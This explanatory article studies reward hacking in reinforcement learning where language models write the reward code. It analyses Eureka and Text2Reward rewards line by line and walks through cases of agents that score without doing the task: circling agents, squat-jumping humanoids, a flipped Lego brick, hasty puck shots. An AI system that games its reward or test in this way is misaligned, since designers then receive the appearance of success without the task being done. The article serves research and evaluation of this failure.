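# Reward hacking of reward code written by language models

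## How language models write reward code

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers use it to train robots in simulation and agents that play games. Someone has to write the reward function, the rule that computes the reward. Since 2023, several research groups have had large language models write it as program code. A reward function written this way is called a generated reward. An agent trained on a generated reward sometimes collects the reward without doing the task its designers intended, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

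### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent learns by acting in an environment, which for robots is usually a physics simulator. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment (such as the robot's joint angles or the position of a cube), takes an action such as a set of motor commands, and receives a reward. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from a starting position to a reset, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training changes the policy over many episodes to increase the return.

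Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The choice of γ makes a large difference. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, a system in which a language model writes reward code and a person criticises the outcome, used values from 0.85 to 0.99 depending on the simulator and the learning algorithm. A reward of 1 that lies 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.6 when γ is 0.99, and for about 0.0003 when γ is 0.85.

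The most obvious rewards are hard to learn from. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, the natural reward is sparse: 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moves mostly at random and almost never opens the door, so nearly every episode returns zero and gives no information about which movements came closer. A dense reward gives a signal at every step, for example by increasing as the gripper approaches the handle. Adding intermediate rewards like this is called shaping, and each component, such as a distance bonus or a penalty for wasted energy, is called a reward term. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but the generated rewards discussed below do not take that form.

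Shaping rewards by hand is slow. A 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues found that 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled designed their rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were sub-optimal.

### The reward design problem

Eureka, the best-known system for automating this work, cites that survey as motivation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, state the problem using a definition that Singh and colleagues had given in 2010. It has four parts:

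- a world model M = (S, A, T), made up of the possible states, the possible actions, and a transition function that determines what follows from each action;
- a space of reward functions, which for Eureka means rewards written as code;
- a learning algorithm, written A_M, which takes a reward R and returns a policy that optimises R in the world M;
- a fitness function F, which takes a finished policy and returns a single number. This is the task score.

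The aim is to find the reward R that maximizes F(A_M(R)), the task score of the policy trained on R. R does not have to resemble F. The learning algorithm uses only R, and the designer queries F only after training, by submitting a policy and getting back a number.

The benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used supply an F for each task. Four of them show how much these scores vary:

| Task | What the robot should do | Task score F |
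|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | How long the pole stays up |
| FrankaCabinet | Open a cabinet door with a robot arm | 1 if the door's position exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained since the previous step |
| ShadowHand | Turn an object to a target orientation | Number of targets reached in a row, each to within 0.1 radians |

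### Eureka's loop

The loop starts with a prompt to GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in the main experiments. The prompt contains the task description, general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables. A script extracts this code and leaves out any existing reward. The reward function that GPT-4 writes may use only variables that belong to the environment's class, and it must return the total reward and a dictionary with the value of each reward term.

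The system samples 16 candidate rewards independently from this prompt. Some fail to run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. The system then trains a policy on each working candidate with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) in a simulator that runs on graphics processors, and computes F for each policy.

The candidate with the highest F wins the round. GPT-4 then receives its code and its training statistics, which Ma and colleagues call "reward reflection". These statistics give the value of every reward term at intervals during training, alongside the task score and the episode length. The prompt also includes rules of thumb for reading them. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term barely changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it, and if one term is much larger than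 the others, GPT-4 should bring it into range. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates. The loop runs for five rounds, so one run can train up to 80 policies. Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, and each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

When Ma and colleagues sent back only the task score and withheld the statistics on the individual terms, the average normalised score on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator fell by 28.6%. They also found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 one-shot rewards, meaning rewards used as first written.

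In each round of the loop, the prompt contains only the latest winner and its statistics, so anything learned in the second round carries over to the fifth only if the code still reflects it. Which candidate wins also depends partly on luck, because each one gets a single training run. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evaluation noisier, and they retrain with the final reward five times before reporting its score.

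### A published reward, line by line

The function below comes from the first round of a Eureka run on the ShadowHand task, in which a five-fingered robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. It appears here in mathematical shorthand instead of the original Python.

```
inputs: q, g
d = |q · g − 1| / 2
r = exp(−20 · d)
rotation_temp = 20
total = r
terms = {rotation: r}
return total, terms
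```

The inputs in the first line are the object's current orientation q and the target orientation g. Each is a quaternion, a list of four numbers that encodes a 3D rotation.

The second line multiplies the two quaternions entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is 1 when the quaternions are identical. Subtracting 1, taking the absolute value and halving the result gives an error, d, that ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

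The next line turns this error into a reward, r, between 0 and 1 that falls steeply as the error grows. Every orientation can be written as two quaternions, one the negative of the other. If the two quaternions being compared have matching signs, r is about 0.71 per step when the object is 30 degrees off target and about 0.05 when it is 90 degrees off.

The line that sets `rotation_temp` has no effect. Eureka prompts GPT-4 to include a named "temperature" variable that controls how steep such a curve is, and GPT-4 defined one but wrote the number 20 directly into the formula above it. The last three lines set the total reward equal to the rotation term, list that term in the dictionary, and return the reward and the dictionary.

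During training this term rose quickly from 0.03 to 0.31 and then hardly changed, while the average number of targets reached in a row climbed from 0 to 8.83. This is partly because a new target appears whenever the hand reaches the old one, which pushes the error up again. Ma and colleagues also added the benchmark's own success bonus to whatever GPT-4 wrote for this task and one similar task, so the policy did not learn from the printed function alone.

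In the next round GPT-4 kept the rotation term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The new code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) only when the angular speed is above 5. This penalty shrinks as speed increases, when it should grow. It is close to 1 just above the threshold but about 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the code penalizes moderate spinning and barely penalizes fast spinning. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each number comes from one training run, so the rise may be noise, but the reward with the highest score wins the round regardless.

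### Feedback from a person

Text2Reward uses feedback from a person to improve the reward code, whereas Eureka uses training statistics. Its prompt describes the environment as a compact set of Python classes, which an expert prepares. The prompt also lists the usual components of a reward for handling objects: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty on large actions. It can also include a worked example from a similar task. The system runs the generated code before training to catch errors, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

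After training, a person watches videos of the policy and looks at the learning curve, without seeing any code. They describe what the robot did and what should change, and the next prompt combines this text with the previous reward code. Xie and colleagues demonstrate this on Stack Cube, a task where the robot must place cube A on cube B and let go. The first policy stacked the cube but kept hold of it. The person said that the robot should release cube A, and the revised code added a reward for letting go. The new policy succeeded only some of the time, so the next comment asked for a denser reward. These two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when the first draft had been written with a worked example in the prompt, but drafts written without one improved less.

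A person can notice things that the loop's metrics don't measure. For example, when the instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, the human feedback specified which way up its torso should be, which the instruction had not. But the method depends on how well the observer describes the problem, and in these experiments the observers were the researchers. The observer also comments only on the current policy, whereas Eureka ranks 16 alternatives.

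### From 2023 to current practice

In 2023 Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Xie and colleagues reported that Text2Reward's rewards performed about as well as or better than expert ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

The basic method is still in use. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) groups Eureka and Text2Reward together as methods that produce a policy by having a model write a reward, read the training results and revise the reward. The reward code itself stays in the simulator. The system prompt in *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing pieces of earlier rewards, repeats Eureka's almost word for word.

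Some versions of the search now train fewer policies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, compares a standard search that trains 40 policies with a method called CARD that trains four. Reward writing has also become one task among several for more general agents. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) covers a system that splits an instruction into subtasks, writes candidate rewards, trains policies and then judges videos of the results alongside the reward logs. The paper also covers coding agents that edit the training code and launch experiments. Such agents sometimes start from existing reward code. In the quadruped project that *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) documents, the agent found reward terms in openly available code, then ported and tuned them.

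All of these systems have to use something measurable as a proxy for what the designers want, and a loop like Eureka's uses two. The first is the generated reward, which the policy learns to maximise during training. The second is the task score, F, which determines which reward survives to the next round and which one the designers finally keep. Ma and colleagues concede that F "may not fully align with human intent". A fault in the generated reward can show up as a low task score, but the loop has no other measurement that would expose a fault in the task score.

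## What counts as exploiting a generated reward

Designers never fully write down what they want from an agent. Theorists call this unwritten standard the true reward, and the generated reward and the task score are both proxies for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in these terms. Its result explains why almost any reward code could go wrong, but determining whether a particular agent has exploited a particular reward requires a different definition.

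### When a proxy is hackable

The formal definition compares policies by expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Write J_proxy(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the proxy, and J_true(π) for its expected return from the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

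A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return, and an unhackable pair if no such change exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

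That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its expected proxy return rises to 0.5 and its expected true return falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions by chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return.

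The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · N_π(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and N_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that policy π does so. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is a direction in which return increases. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Because a stochastic policy can change its probabilities by any small amount, such a change is always possible from some policy.

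The result still holds when only policies within any small margin of the best return are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, where there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward. But PPO, which most of the experiments here use, trains policies whose action probabilities can vary continuously, so they are not limited to a finite set. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, so it does not strictly apply to a robot with continuous joint angles, though continuous control gives a policy more ways to vary.

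Nearly every generated reward is therefore hackable, including those that produce excellent policies. The theorem concerns which policies exist, and training may never reach the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also point out that the definition counts harmless mismatches. For example, a policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it.

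*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive and proposes a threshold on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the proposal formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

For reward code, the difficulty is choosing the reference. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5% of episodes. Agents trained without any generated reward reached it in 2.3%. If those agents are the reference, the circling agent clears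 the threshold, although anyone watching it would say it was gaming the reward.

### A working definition

A trained policy exploits a generated reward if the same behaviour earns it a high return from that reward and causes it to fail the intended task. "High" means high compared with what a competent attempt at the task would earn from the same code. The circling agent qualifies because walking forward earns reward and keeps the agent away from the key.

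The requirement of a common explanation excludes cases where high return and task failure merely coincide. For example, a robot arm might earn most of the available reward by reaching a cabinet handle, then pull on it and fail because its gripper slips. The arm was still attempting the task. Someone has to look at what the agent did to tell this case from exploitation, because return and success rate can be the same in both. Wang and colleagues automatically flag training runs with high return and low success, but they describe the flag as a heuristic and "not proof of reward hacking".

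### Failures that resemble exploits

Some failures begin with code that misuses the simulator's interface. In the grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. Wang and colleagues found generated rewards that got these numbers wrong. Such code runs without an error but rewards the wrong action. This leads to an exploit if the agent discovers the wrongly rewarded action and repeats it, but not if the return stays low.

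These errors depend heavily on the prompt. Once the prompt described the interface completely, every initial and final reward function from the study's three language models passed checks for invalid actions and undocumented variables. In an earlier test by Xie and colleagues, about 9% of functions written without a worked example used another class's variable or invented one, but such errors usually stop the program before training begins.

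A reward can also contain terms too weak to guide learning, in which case the agent has both a low return and a low success rate. *SOLE-R1* (2026) makes a similar distinction for video-language models that score a robot's progress directly, without reward code. It uses "reward hacking" for cases where the model scores a failed attempt as a success, and "signal-limited" for cases where the model's scores and the robot's true success are both low.

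Ma and colleagues print a good example of a weak term, in a reward that human engineers had written. One robot hand throws an object for another to catch, and the reward is

exp(−0.2 × (50 × distance + angle))

where the distance is measured to the goal position and the angle is the error in orientation, in radians. An extra 0.1 of distance costs as much as 5 radians of rotation, which is more than the largest possible orientation error. During training the average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while the angle stayed near 2.2. Given these numbers, GPT-4 set out to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but its new formula halved the coefficient on the angle, from 0.2 to 0.1.

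Sometimes the reward is sound and the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. In Stack Cube, Text2Reward's first policy stacked a cube and never let go. This was not an exploit, because the reward code that Xie and colleagues published gives more for letting go. Holding the cube in place earns at most 3 per step: up to 1 for keeping the gripper close, 1 for the grasp, and up to 1 for having the cube near its goal. Releasing it so that it rests on the other cube earns 5. Training did not reach this higher reward, perhaps because letting go too early loses up to 2 per step.

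That verdict depends on the episode continuing after a successful release. If success ended the episode, the robot would receive a reward of 5 only once, whereas holding on for the rest of a long episode would be worth about 20 at a discount factor of 0.85. Holding would then be an exploit, even though the code and the behaviour would be the same.

More training can reveal a failure of optimisation, and so can retraining the same code with new random seeds. When Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper on its standard reward, extending training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes raised the average return from 453 to 882. They also trained agents on five generated DoorKey rewards with five seeds each, and estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success (interval 66% to 100%). For the hopper, the estimate was 7%, also with a wide interval, so one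 poor run there is weak evidence about the reward.

A user may also dislike the robot's behaviour because the instruction was ambiguous. In Text2Reward, for example, the instruction "lie down" didn't specify which way up the four-legged Ant robot should be, and the user objected to the result. The reward matched the instruction, which left out the user's preference. In a separate test of the same instruction, Xie and colleagues judged 98 of 100 runs successful. One way to identify such cases is to show the instruction and a video of the behaviour to someone who knows nothing else about the project. If that person would accept the behaviour, the fault lies in the instruction.

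Finally, a policy can succeed at the task in an unsafe way. A robot told only to open a cabinet can pull either the handle or the edge of the door, but Xie and colleagues point out that pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. The designers have good reason to change such a reward, but the robot did what they asked. Some cases fall between success and failure. For a door-opening task, one generated reward omitted the last stage of the expert version, which steadied the door, and policies learned faster as a result. If the task included steadying the door, those policies completed only part of it.

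### Two borderline policies

Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and a policy trained on the first version moved forward in squat jumps. The code rewarded forward velocity and penalized energy use, strained joints and falling, but it didn't describe a running gait. The benchmark's task score measures forward progress, so it also counts the jumps.

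Whether this policy failed depends on whether the task was to run or to move fast. It is an exploit when judged against the instruction, because the humanoid earned the velocity reward by jumping instead of running, but it is a legitimate solution when judged against the task score. Anyone who claims that an agent exploited a reward therefore has to specify which statement of the task it failed. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case with a standard benchmark, in which a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel itself was not a failure if the task was only to move fast.

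A policy that succeeds half the time is harder to classify. After one round of human feedback, the Stack Cube policy sometimes completed the task and sometimes failed. Suppose it released the cube in half of its episodes and kept holding it in place in the rest. The revised code gives a reward of 10 per step for a stacked cube that the robot has released, and about 5 for one that it still holds. Because holding the cube gets only half the reward of releasing it, the failures look like unfinished learning. If the code gave both outcomes the same reward, it would not favor releasing the cube, and the episodes where the robot kept holding it would be exploits. The average return over all episodes doesn't show which case applies, so the successful episodes have to be compared with the failed ones.

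Risk complicates the comparison. If a clumsy release knocks the cube off, the robot earns at most 1 per step until it recovers. Ignoring recovery, letting go pays better than holding only if

10p + (1 − p) > 5

where p is the chance that the release works. The robot should therefore hold on unless p exceeds about 0.44. A robot that cannot yet release cleanly may be doing the best it can under the reward, even though a more skilled one would earn more by finishing. It is reasonable to call this a learning failure, but the reward contributes to it by making caution pay.

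### Do generated rewards fail differently from human-written ones?

These definitions apply regardless of who wrote the reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Pan and colleagues designed those proxies to study hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary human-written rewards fail.

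One clear difference is the number of rewards tested. Eureka's main experiments trained up to 80 policies per run, so they could have tested as many as 11,600 generated rewards across all runs and tasks. Even an exploit that few rewards allow could appear many times in a search this large, although the search discards most of the rewards it tries.

Another difference is that a loop like Eureka's trains on code that no person has read. Ma and colleagues argue that generated rewards are easier to inspect than human-written ones, and they illustrate this with two rewards for PushBlock, a task where two robot hands push a block. The human version is cluttered with disabled lines left over from earlier attempts. The generated version is short and clearly labelled, but it contains a fault that a reader can find in a few minutes. The human code measures the distance from the block's left handle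 to a left target and from its right handle to a right target. The generated code measures the distance from a single point on the block to both targets. That point can't reach both at once, and the combined reward from the two target terms is highest when it sits exactly on one target, instead of midway between them. The error may have done little harm in practice, since the terms change slowly with distance.

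Language models may also copy familiar patterns, along with their faults. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that giving a model expert-written templates makes its code more likely to run but "risks inheriting design flaws". Text2Reward provides direct evidence of copying. For a task where a robot pushes a chair, Xie and colleagues removed that task's expert reward from the pool of worked examples. The generated code still reproduced several of the expert reward's terms with the same coefficients, including a tilt penalty of 0.2 and an action penalty of 0.000001. The model probably copied them from the example in the prompt, which came from a related task.

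However, many generated rewards are not copies. Without worked examples in the prompt, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with human rewards for the same tasks, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still produced better task scores than the human rewards. Ma and colleagues interpret this as evidence of new design principles. An engineer's experience of how human-written rewards go wrong may therefore be less useful for checking generated ones.

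This evidence does not establish that agents exploit generated rewards more often than human-written ones. Wang and colleagues trained agents on both kinds, but they compared success rates, which do not separate exploits from other failures. In a navigation task called FourRooms, agents succeeded in 20% of episodes with one-shot generated rewards, 18% with hand-written ones and 27% with no shaping. Their audit of generated code identifies recurring faults but does not give a rate for each. None of the studies discussed here made a fair comparison. That would require training agents on both kinds of reward for the same tasks, with the same algorithm and budget, and having people classify the failures from video without knowing who wrote the code.

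## Distance and orientation terms that can be satisfied without doing the task

Reward code for robots usually includes a term for how close two things are, and often a term for which way an object points. An agent can score well on both without doing the task. For example, a gripper has to be near a cube to lift it, but it can stay there without lifting it.

### Why generated rewards rely on geometry

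A physics simulator stores the position and orientation of every object, so these variables appear throughout the environment code that a language model reads. The reward code usually has to compute from them whether the robot has poured the water or stacked the blocks. Distance is also a convenient dense reward because it has a value in every state and changes smoothly.

Prompts also encourage distance terms. The prompt in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), the CARD paper, lists the distance between the gripper and the object as the first part of a reward. For their continuous-control tasks, Wang and colleagues steered the model towards bonuses for reducing distance and away from bonuses for events.

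In an older system called Language to Rewards (L2R), the language model picks from a menu of ready-made reward terms instead of writing free-form code. Ma and colleagues built a version of L2R as a baseline for Eureka. For tasks with two robot hands, its menu had three entries: bring two things closer, move two things apart, and match two orientations. For a task where the hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, the model chose six terms, all of which reward bringing one thing closer to another. None describes tilting the kettle. The resulting policy succeeded 7% of the time.

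Distance terms work well when reducing distance is the whole task. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to bring its tip within 5 cm of a target. Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 77% of episodes with one-shot generated rewards, compared with 65% with no shaping and 75% with hand-written rewards. Distance terms cause problems when getting close is only the first stage of the task.

Potential-based shaping avoids part of this problem, because it pays for changes in distance instead of for distance itself. The added reward has the form

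F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Let Φ be minus the distance to a handle, in metres. Moving 10 cm closer then earns about 0.1, and moving back loses about 0.1. A gripper that hovers 5 cm from the handle earns 0.0005 per step when γ is 0.99. Compare a term of the form 1 / (1 + 20 × distance), which GPT-4 wrote for the cabinet task discussed below. It gives the hovering gripper 0.5 at every step.

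*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers of generated rewards either use this form or justify not using it. But the form protects only an existing task reward. In some generated rewards, distance is the entire reward, so there is no separate task reward to protect.

### The upside-down Lego brick

Human engineers made mistakes of this kind before language models wrote any rewards. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, so they added rewards for the stages before it:

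| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingers are inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

The grasp condition doesn't involve the gripper. Popov and colleagues reasoned that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. That is true of the whole brick, but the code measures the height of a single point on it. In one version they chose the wrong point, and the agent got the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

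In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article on agents that satisfy an objective literally, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify the point as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top and is much easier than picking the brick up and placing it on the other one. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are also geometric, and the researchers note that it is easy to leave one out.

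Popov and colleagues met two other failures while designing these terms. In one, the reaching and grasping rewards produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Adding a reach reward made the arm learn to grasp much sooner, but it then learned nothing further. It learned the full task only when they also rewarded it for carrying the brick towards the stacking position.

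### A puck that stops just short

FetchSlide is a benchmark task in which a simulated arm hits a puck so that it slides to a target, usually beyond the arm's reach. The attempt succeeds if the puck is less than 5 cm from the target. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one Eureka used, wrote this reward for the task:

r = −(distance from puck to target) − 0.01 × (size of the action)

Distances are in metres. Once the puck has stopped and the arm is still, the reward depends only on where the puck lies.

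| Puck rests at | Reward per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | −0.04 | Success |
| 6 cm | −0.06 | Failure |
| 8 cm | −0.08 | Failure |

Moving the puck from 8 cm to 6 cm gains 0.02, the same as moving it from 6 cm to 4 cm, even though only the second move turns failure into success. The reward has no term for crossing the 5 cm boundary. The action penalty can also cancel the gain, since an action of size 2 is penalized 0.02 per step.

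This matters when an agent cannot place the puck perfectly. Suppose one policy always leaves it 6 cm from the target, while another leaves it 2 cm away half the time and 12 cm away the other half. The first policy never succeeds and averages a reward of −0.06 per step once the puck is at rest. The second succeeds in half its episodes but averages −0.07, so the generated reward ranks it lower.

The reward also counts the distance at every step, even before the arm hits the puck, so it penalizes taking time to aim. For example, suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and the puck starts 40 cm from the target, ignoring discounting and the action penalty. One robot hits the puck at once, and the puck slides steadily for 10 steps and stops 6 cm from the target. This robot's return is about −4.7. Another robot spends 10 steps lining up the shot, and its puck then slides steadily for 10 steps and stops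 4 cm from the target. This robot succeeds, but its return is lower, at about −7.4.

The hasty robot would meet the definition of an exploit, because rushing both earns it the higher return and makes it miss. But a robot that was both quick and accurate would earn more than either of these two, and the target is still the highest-scoring place for the puck to stop, so the reward does not favor missing in general. A policy trained on this reward succeeded in only 14% of test episodes, which could be because it rushed its shots or because the shot is hard to learn.

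For a related task, FetchPickAndPlace, GPT-4o wrote a reward that does jump at the boundary. The reward is 1 when the object is within 5 cm of the target, and minus the distance in meters otherwise. Moving the object from 6 cm to 4 cm away raises the reward by 1.06, while moving it from 8 cm to 6 cm away raises it by only 0.02.

### Half a turn that counts as no error

Orientation is harder to code than distance because each orientation corresponds to two quaternions, one the negative of the other. Let d be the dot product of the object's quaternion and the target's. If the two orientations match, d is either 1 or −1. If they are half a turn apart, d is 0. In general, the absolute value of d is the cosine of half the angle between the two orientations.

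Besides the first-round function examined earlier, Ma and colleagues print another Eureka reward for ShadowHand, the object-turning task. Its orientation factor is

exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d))

According to a comment in the code, the minimum is meant to keep the error between 0 and 1, but min(d, 1 − d) ranges from −1 to 0.5.

| d | Angle from target | min(d, 1 − d) | Orientation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
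| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | −1 | 1.65 |

In the table, an object turned 180 degrees away from the target earns a factor of 1.00, the same as a perfectly aligned object at d = 1. The factor for an aligned object is either 1.00 or 1.65, depending only on the sign of the quaternion.

When d is negative, the factor correctly rises steadily as the object approaches the target, but when d is between 0 and 0.5, the factor rises as the object turns away. In that range, an object 150 degrees off target has a factor of about 0.88, which falls to 0.78 if the hand turns the object 30 degrees closer and rises to 1.00 if it turns the object 30 degrees further away. If the simulator lets d pass smoothly from positive to negative as the object keeps turning, the factor then continues to rise until the object has gone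 the long way round to the target.

The first-round ShadowHand reward has the opposite fault. It gives a perfectly aligned object about two billionths, the lowest value it can produce, if the object's quaternion has the opposite sign from the target's. In their L2R baseline, Ma and colleagues avoid both faults by computing the angle with an arcsine that gives the same answer for either sign, and one of the human rewards they print does the same. GPT-4 may not have seen such a formula for this task, because Eureka's script removes the existing reward code from the prompt.

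The same ShadowHand function multiplies the orientation factor by a second factor, which concerns the fingertips. For each of the five fingertips, the code measures the distance x to the centre of the object in metres, and then computes

- exp(−10x) if the fingertip is within 0.1 of the object;
- 1 if it is farther away.

The factor is the average of these five values. A fingertip 5 cm from the object's centre contributes 0.61, and one 9 cm away contributes 0.41. A fingertip outside the threshold contributes 1, the maximum, because the code multiplies its distance by 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. The multiplication was apparently meant to stop distant fingertips from contributing anything.

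Only a penalty works against this. The function subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is outside the threshold, and the amount is the same for one fingertip as for five. For an object aligned at d = 1, the totals are:

| Fingertips | Total reward |
|---|---|
| All five at 5 cm | 0.61 |
| Four at 5 cm, one outside the threshold | 0.19 |
| All five outside the threshold | 0.50 |

Once one fingertip is outside the threshold, each further fingertip that leaves adds to the reward. At d = −1, where the orientation factor is 1.65, five fingertips at 5 cm earn 1.00 and five outside the threshold earn 1.15, so the hand earns more reward with its fingertips away from the object.

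This analysis comes entirely from reading the published code, and Ma and colleagues do not report that any agent exploited the reward. The policy trained on this reward did better than one trained on the human-written reward. Its normalised score was 1.45, where 0 is the score from training on the task score alone and 1 is the score from training on the human-written reward.

The success bonus that Ma and colleagues added during training may explain part of the gap between the code and the result. The human-written reward for ShadowHand includes a bonus for reaching the current target, so they added the same bonus to the generated rewards to make the comparison fair. They regard it as part of the environment, since Eureka still had no access to the task score. But the bonus requires an error below 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, so a hand that held its object half a turn from the target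 would never have received it. The bonus therefore gave the policy an incentive to align the object, regardless of what the printed function rewarded.

The generated terms probably helped as well, because the score was well above 0. That comparison is imperfect, since the bonus and the task score are slightly different signals. To find out whether the half-turn fault matters in practice, one could train a policy on the printed function without the bonus and record the angles at which it holds the object.

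This function's correlation with the human reward was −0.26, and Ma and colleagues take such negatively correlated rewards as evidence of new design principles. Judging by the code, though, at least some of the negative correlation seems to arise simply because parts of the function increase when they should decrease.

CARD's published code contains another orientation term that may reward a robot for doing nothing. In a task where the robot unlocks a door, the term depends on the first of the four numbers in the lock's quaternion. Software differs in whether it puts the cosine of half the rotation angle first or last. If the cosine comes first, that number is already at its maximum of 1 when the lock has not turned from its reference position. The printed code does not show which order applies, so this is only a possible fault, and a reader checking the reward would need to know the order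 to detect it.

### How much the task itself is worth

A proximity term does little harm if finishing the task is worth far more. Eureka's reward for FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet, is a good example. It adds three terms:

- 1 / (1 + 20 × the distance from the gripper to the handle);
- exp(−20 × the summed distances from the two fingers to the handle);
- exp(20 × the drawer's opening).

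The first two terms can never exceed 1 each, so being near the handle earns at most 2. The third grows quickly as the drawer opens:

| Drawer opening | Opening term | Most that proximity can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (closed) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.055 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 2 |
| 0.39 (success threshold) | about 2,400 | 2 |

A gripper that hovers at the handle of a closed drawer earns at most 3 per step. At the success threshold, the robot earns about 800 times as much. Opening the drawer by only 0.055 adds as much reward as the two proximity terms can provide at their maximum. The policy trained on this reward had a normalised score of 11.98, meaning that it improved on training with the task score alone by about 12 times as much as the policy trained on the human reward did.

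Under Eureka's rule, GPT-4 should scale oversized reward terms down into range. That could have spoiled this function by shrinking the reward term for opening, which would make hovering at the handle relatively more rewarding. The rule helps when the oversized term is a proximity bonus, but the prompt doesn't distinguish such a bonus from the term for the task itself.

A very large task term also weakens the penalties in the same reward. Next to a reward of 2,400, a penalty of ordinary size for jerky movement or excessive force has almost no effect, so training does little to discourage the robot from opening the drawer roughly.

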